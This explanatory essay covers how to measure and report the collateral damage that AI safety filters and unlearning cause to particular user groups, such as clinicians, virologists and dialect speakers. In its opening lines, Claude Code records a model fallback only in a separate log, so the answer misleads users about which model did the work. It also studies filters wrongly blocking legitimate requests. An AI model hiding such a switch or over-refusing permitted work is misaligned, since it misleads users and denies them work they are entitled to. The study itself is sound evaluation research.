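Even a disclosed fallback can be easy to miss in automated work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work, and an ordinary user who read only the answer could easily have attributed Opus 4.8's mistakes to Fable 5.

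## How to choose and report the comparison data

The rates published for Claude Fable 5 differed so widely because they measured different things. A developer should therefore decide what to measure before collecting inputs. The table compares the main choices.

| Comparison data | Question it answers | Best case for it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark | Did the intervention damage the model's broad abilities? | Cheap, comparable with published scores, and quick to expose a method that wrecks the whole model | Gives specialists' questions little or no weight |
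| Sample of real traffic | How often will current users notice a change? | Contains real requests in their real proportions | Swamps small groups and leaves out people who have gone |
| Separate test for each user group | Who loses, and how much? | Can detect a large loss with a few hundred questions | Misses groups that nobody thought of |
| Adjacent content | How precisely does the intervention separate harmful from harmless material? | Looks where damage is most likely | Overstates the loss to a typical user and depends on who picks the neighbors |
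| Automated search for failures | What can go wrong? | Finds failures that nobody would have guessed | Gives no failure rate, as with the questions that Ko and colleagues searched for |

The system with the best average score can be the wrong choice for a particular job. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, gave five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, divided equally among seven findings. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8 percent, compared with 62.0 percent for Lingshu. But MedGemma detected only 38 percent of collapsed lungs, which can kill within hours, while Lingshu detected 67 percent. Lingshu was also more accurate across all the questions about this finding, including those on X-rays without a collapsed lung. Two other models detected none of the 432 cases and explained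 in fluent anatomical language why the lungs looked normal. No safety intervention caused these failures, but a user could easily miss a similar failure caused by a filter.

There is also a strong case for using real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying old conversations by deleting the old model's last reply, having a new model write another, and grading the result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared this method with a set of difficult prompts that had provoked bad behavior before. In 13 cases where the rate of some forbidden output later changed by at least half, replaying traffic predicted the direction of the change 12 times. The difficult prompts predicted it 7 times, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers measured misbehavior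 rather than collateral damage, but their result is a reason not to use difficult prompts to estimate how often anything happens in ordinary use.

### Three ways to weight the same losses

Suppose a new filter affects four groups as follows. A loss of one point means one more request in a hundred gets no good answer.

| Group | Share of use | Loss (points) | Extra failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
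| Everyday users | 97% | 0 | 0 |
| Biology students | 2% | 5 | 1,000 |
| Clinicians | 0.9% | 20 | 1,800 |
| Virologists | 0.1% | 60 | 600 |

The loss is 0.34 points when groups are weighted by traffic, 21.25 points when they are weighted equally, and 60 points for the worst group.

The traffic figure helps a developer decide whether the filter's total benefit outweighs its total harm. It can also guide repairs if the developer breaks it down by group. Clinicians account for more than half of the extra failures, so improving the filter for them would prevent the most failures, even though individual virologists fare worse.

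Equal weights are useful for comparing two versions of a filter when nobody yet knows who will use the product, but the result depends on how the developer divides users into groups. Merging clinicians and virologists into one group of "professionals" gives that group a loss of 24 points and lowers the equal-weight average to 9.7. Dividing everyday users into ten groups, none of which loses anything, lowers the average to 6.5. The average therefore means little unless the developer fixes the groups in advance.

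The worst-group figure shows whether some people need an exemption, another product or a delay to the launch, but it is the least stable of the three. If several small groups have similar true losses, sampling error will often determine which has the highest measured loss, so a developer should test that group again before acting on the result.

Choosing between these numbers is partly an ethical question. Suppose the developer could use a different filter that causes a 1-point loss for every group. The traffic average would rise from 0.34 to 1, so someone who counts every use equally would keep the original filter. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off group would switch, because the largest loss would fall from 60 points to 1. Both people accept the same figures, so better measurement can't settle their disagreement.

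Counting every use equally is close to utilitarianism. Protecting the worst-off is close to the philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle*, which favors the arrangement that is best for them. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) apply this principle to machine learning and treat accuracy as a resource to distribute. They also acknowledge objections, including that the principle is extremely risk-averse. In the example, under a literal worst-group rule, a filter that causes a 59-point loss for everyone would be better than one that causes a 60-point loss for virologists and no loss for most people.

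One alternative, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to the economist John Harsanyi, is utilitarianism with diminishing returns. Everyone counts equally, but one large loss is worse than many small losses that add up to the same amount. For example, if harm grows with the square of the loss, the original filter causes an average harm of 7.7 and the 1-point filter causes 1. By this measure the 1-point filter is better than the original, but the 59-point filter, with an average harm of 3,481, is far worse than either.

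The group that loses most may also not be the worst off. Rawls's principle concerns how well off people end up, not how much they lose. A virologist who loses 60 points may have colleagues and other tools to turn to, while speakers of African American English may lose only 5 points from a model that already served them badly. A developer should therefore publish each group's scores before and after the change, as well as the difference.

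### "Benign" according to which policy?

A test of wrongful blocking depends on which requests count as acceptable, and that can differ between products. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 265 images and 28 policies for settings such as social media, family services, medical education and online shops. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "allow" under some combinations of policies and "block" under others.

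To label the images, AI models recorded facts about each one, such as whether it shows a nipple or has a medical purpose. Fixed rules then turned those facts into decisions. The table applies the benchmark's five nudity rules to three pictures, assuming nothing else in them breaks a rule.

| Policy | Breast self-examination with visible nipple | Nude in an oil painting | Person in a swimsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
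| General social media | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Family service | Block | Block | Block |
| Medical education | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Lingerie shop | Block | Block | Allow |
| Creative community | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Flagging the self-examination picture is thus a false positive under two of the policies and correct under the other three. The social media policy is also ambiguous, because its description lists medical content as allowed but its rule makes exceptions for nipples only in art, culture and sport. The benchmark would therefore count allowing the picture as an error, although Meta's real policy permits female nipples in health contexts. Developers should check their labels for such conflicts before attributing errors to a filter.

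Song and colleagues also tested whether filters follow the policy they receive. They paired policies that require opposite decisions on the same image and gave credit only when a filter got both decisions right. A filter that ignores the policy would score 0 percent, and random guessing would score about 25 percent. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialized safety filter, scored 3.2 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 percent, and the researchers' own larger filter scored 72.1 percent. A hospital that adds a medical exception to its written policy therefore can't assume its filter will apply the exception.

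Reports also need to count false positives separately from legitimate requests that the developer blocks on purpose. Suppose virologists send 100 legitimate requests, and the policy forbids 60 of them as too risky. The filter blocks those 60 and also 10 of the 40 that the policy allows. The false-positive rate is 25 percent, but the filter blocks 70 percent of the virologists' requests. If the developer then forbids all virology without changing the filter, the number of false positives falls to zero, but the filter still blocks 70 percent of the requests.

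A developer should therefore report both figures for each group. The remedies also differ. Retraining the filter can reduce false positives, but only a policy change or a verified-access program can help people whose work the policy restricts.

### People who leave the sample

A sample of traffic has a *selection problem*, because an intervention can change who is in it. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the process with a simple model. If a group has $n_t$ users in month $t$, a share $r$ of them stays and $b$ new users join, then

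$$n_{t+1} = r\,n_t + b$$

and the group's size settles at $b/(1-r)$. Suppose that a service has 9,900 ordinary users and 100 clinicians, who each send one request a month. Ten new clinicians join each month and 90 percent of the others stay, so their number is stable. A new filter then blocks 1 percent of ordinary requests and half of the clinicians' requests, or 1.49 percent overall. If this drives away half of the clinicians each month, their number falls toward 20 and the overall rate falls to 1.10 percent. The filter looks a quarter less intrusive, although it hasn't changed.

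Accuracy can improve in the same misleading way. As *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out, a shrinking minority contributes less to the overall score, even if its own accuracy is getting worse. Measuring clinicians separately only partly solves the problem. The clinicians who remain may mostly want help with letters and schedules, so their rate can fall too.

The evidence that people leave chatbots because of their safeguards is mostly indirect. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) assumes that users abandon products, such as speech recognition, that make many errors for them. Hashimoto and colleagues had crowd workers use an autocomplete system to retype tweets in African American English or standard English, then asked whether they would keep using it. When the researchers trained the system to limit its worst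 losses instead of its average loss, the estimated share of users who would stay rose from 0.70 to 0.85 for the African American English tweets. But the workers were copying assigned tweets, and they only said what they would do. These studies make departures plausible but don't measure how many people have left a chatbot.

A developer can reduce the problem by sampling logs from before the change and running the same requests through both versions. These logs still include requests from people whom the new filter might drive away, though not from those who left because of earlier filters. The logs can also omit important uses. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, API requests, conversations with attached files, and users who did not allow their data to be used for improving models. A hospital's requests could fall under any of these exclusions. Logs may also contain few examples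 of rare requests. If one conversation in 100,000 is a clinician's question about poisoning, the 1.3 million conversations in that study would include only about 13 such questions.

For safety classifiers, *silent running* is often better. The classifier examines live requests and records what it would have blocked without blocking anything, so it doesn't drive users away. Anthropic measured the rate it reported for its next-generation classifiers this way. Hospitals also use this method. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) describes silent trials, in which an AI system runs in its intended setting without affecting patient care, and says they can help to choose thresholds.

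Silent running can expose serious errors before they do any harm. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants had scored 0.90 on a measure where 0.50 is no better than chance, but it scored only 0.50 on new patients. Its developers found differences in the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format, and after corrections the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which a monitor for an AI agent wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field on its first day. The developers fixed the rule before the monitor could block anything, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days.

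However, a silent classifier offers no protection, so a developer facing a severe risk may have to keep an older filter on, and that filter will already have shaped the traffic. Silent running also can't show how much worse a fallback answer is. Medicine has no standard procedure to copy either. *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, led by researchers at Adelaide University, that found large differences in how hospitals run silent trials and a lack of clear guidelines.

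*Recruiting affected people* is the only one of these remedies that can reach those who have already left. A developer could ask former customers, professional societies or community groups for tasks from their own work. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes collecting data directly from people as the most flexible way to build a test. The developer can ask people which groups they belong to, obtain their consent and pay them. This method is also the slowest and most expensive, and it can put an extra burden on already disadvantaged people.

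### Forecasting damage before unlearning

Before unlearning, a developer can try to predict which knowledge is most at risk. Su and colleagues tested this in *PreUnlearn*, using their measurements of how 100 forget sets affected other passages from Wikipedia. They defined the damage to a test set relative to the forgetting achieved:

$$\rho = \frac{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\ \text{on the test set}}{\ln(\text{perplexity after}/\text{perplexity before})\ \text{on the forget set}}$$

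If perplexity doubles on the test set and rises fivefold on the forget set, $\rho$ is about 0.43. A value of 0 means no damage, and a value above 1 means that perplexity rose more on the test set than on the forget set.

Su and colleagues trained statistical models to predict $\rho$ from 80 features of the two sets of texts, including the distance between them. These predictors did not use the language model after unlearning. The researchers trained them on forget sets from nine subjects and tested them on a tenth subject. For each combination of language model and unlearning method, the best of three types of predictor explained 58 to 89 percent of the variation in damage.

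Choosing the best type afterward makes the results look better than they would in practice, though. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B, the three types explained 75, 50 and 26 percent. A developer would probably have chosen the one that explained 50 percent, because it had done best in the earlier cross-validation.

A developer choosing tests mainly needs the right ranking, and the published results on ranking conflict. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for a method called UNDIAL, but elsewhere they report only 0.54 and 0.59 for these methods on Llama-3.1-8B, apparently under the same procedure. They don't explain the difference, so it's safer to plan around the lower figures.

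Even a rough ranking could save specialists' time. A developer removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens might collect passages on immunology, food safety, hospital hygiene and medieval history, and predict the damage to each. Specialists could then write most of their questions about the subjects with the most predicted damage. The developer should also test a random selection of the others, because with a correlation of 0.54 the ranking could be wrong about many subjects, and gradient ascent can damage distant ones. If the predicted damage is too high, the developer could choose a narrower forget set before unlearning.

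The forecast's predictors were trained on the results of 90 earlier unlearning runs. Doing that many runs makes sense for a developer who often uses the same method, but hardly for a single edit. Su and colleagues also did not test RMU, and they predicted perplexity rather than answer quality.

### A procedure for testing and reporting

A developer could combine these methods as follows.

1. **Write down the policy.** For each subject, list what it allows, what it forbids, and which legitimate uses it restricts on purpose. Have several people label the same examples, and settle disagreements before testing.
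2. **List the groups likely to be affected.** Start with the words and subjects in the forget set or the filter's training data. Then add groups from user complaints, older logs, professional bodies and, for unlearning, a forecast of damage.
3. **Collect real tasks.** Ask members of each group for questions from their work, including questions close to the restricted subject. Add ordinary questions to show whether any damage is specific to that group.
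4. **Separate the data.** Keep the test questions out of the forget set, the retain set and the filter's training data. Su and colleagues drew separate sets of passages for forgetting, retention and evaluation. A developer should also put all questions about one document in the same set, so that training on one doesn't give away another.
5. **Fix a margin.** Record a margin and a number of questions for each group before running the test, and explain why any group has a looser margin.
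6. **Run both versions on the same inputs.** Have specialists grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. Count refusals, fallback answers and wrong answers separately.
7. **Publish the results by group.** Give the number of questions, the scores before and after, the uncertainty, the false positives and the legitimate uses blocked on purpose. Report the traffic-weighted average alongside these figures, and name any group that lacked enough data.

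Publishing results by group has a precedent in medicine. Barocas and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate results from clinical trials by race, gender and age. They also cite a warning that readers hardly notice differences between numbers close to 100 percent. For example, a fall in the share of requests answered from 99.8 to 99.0 percent looks trivial, but it means five times as many requests go unanswered. Reporting the failure rates, 0.2 and 1.0 percent, makes the increase easier to see.

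Outside evaluators would make the results more credible, but they usually can't run the version without the safeguard. Outsiders could instead write the questions and grade the answers while the developer runs both versions.

### Objections to testing by group

Cost is the most practical objection, since specialists are expensive and a small company may not be able to recruit enough of them. But some tests can use existing data. Kale and Bajwa, two independent researchers, built their audit from public X-rays and trained no models. Several developers could also share one set of clinical questions if each kept it out of its training data. Collecting a few hundred questions per group would still be a significant expense, which is easier to justify for a major release than for every small update.

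Outside evaluators can use public conversations as a substitute for private traffic, which OpenAI acknowledges they generally can't see. OpenAI tested its replay method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. According to OpenAI, the resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. That may be accurate enough to find a large problem, but a public collection can still contain too few questions from virologists or midwives.

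Testing by group also raises privacy concerns, because it can require knowing who is a patient, who is transgender or who speaks a minority dialect. Guessing this from people's messages may be inaccurate and offensive, and Barocas and colleagues point out that some people may not want such a test at all, whatever its benefits. When the test doesn't depend on who the users are, a developer can sort requests by subject without labeling users. When identity matters, as with dialect, paid volunteers are a better source than private logs.

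Hashimoto and colleagues offer a way to protect minorities in training without group labels, by limiting the loss for any possible group above a chosen size. A tester could similarly report the average loss on the worst-affected 1 percent of requests. This works poorly when answers are either right or wrong, because the worst 1 percent may consist entirely of ordinary mistakes unrelated to any group.

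Critics can also object that there is no end to the subgroups. Five dialects, ten occupations and four age bands make 200 combinations. Kale and Bajwa had this problem with far fewer. They wanted equal numbers of X-rays for each combination of sex, age band, finding and answer. They had only five positive pneumonia cases from men over 80, so they dropped pneumonia and merged the two oldest age bands.

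Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory tests, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory tests, which are designed to establish them. A developer can run quick exploratory tests on many groups, then careful confirmatory tests on a few. For very small groups, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) proposes a statistical method that can give reliable estimates from fewer than 25 observations by using patterns across the whole dataset. If clinicians lose 10 points and speakers of a dialect lose 5, a simple version of such a method would start with an estimate that clinicians who speak the dialect lose 15. That estimate is wrong if the combination causes a problem of its own, so the developer still has to check how well the statistical model fits the data.

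Finally, developers may tune their systems to the new tests, and high scores on those tests may not carry over to other policies. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, the larger of two filters scored 86.8 under the kinds of policy used in its training and 67.0 under policies absent from its training, on a scale that combines missed images with false alarms. The smaller filter fell from 85.6 to 47.8. A developer who published only the higher scores would lead a hospital with its own rules to trust the filter far too much.

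An independent body could keep some of the questions secret, replace them regularly and include at least one group that it doesn't announce in advance. A developer who tunes a model to answer clinicians' published questions may also make it better for clinicians in general, in which case scores on the secret questions should rise too.
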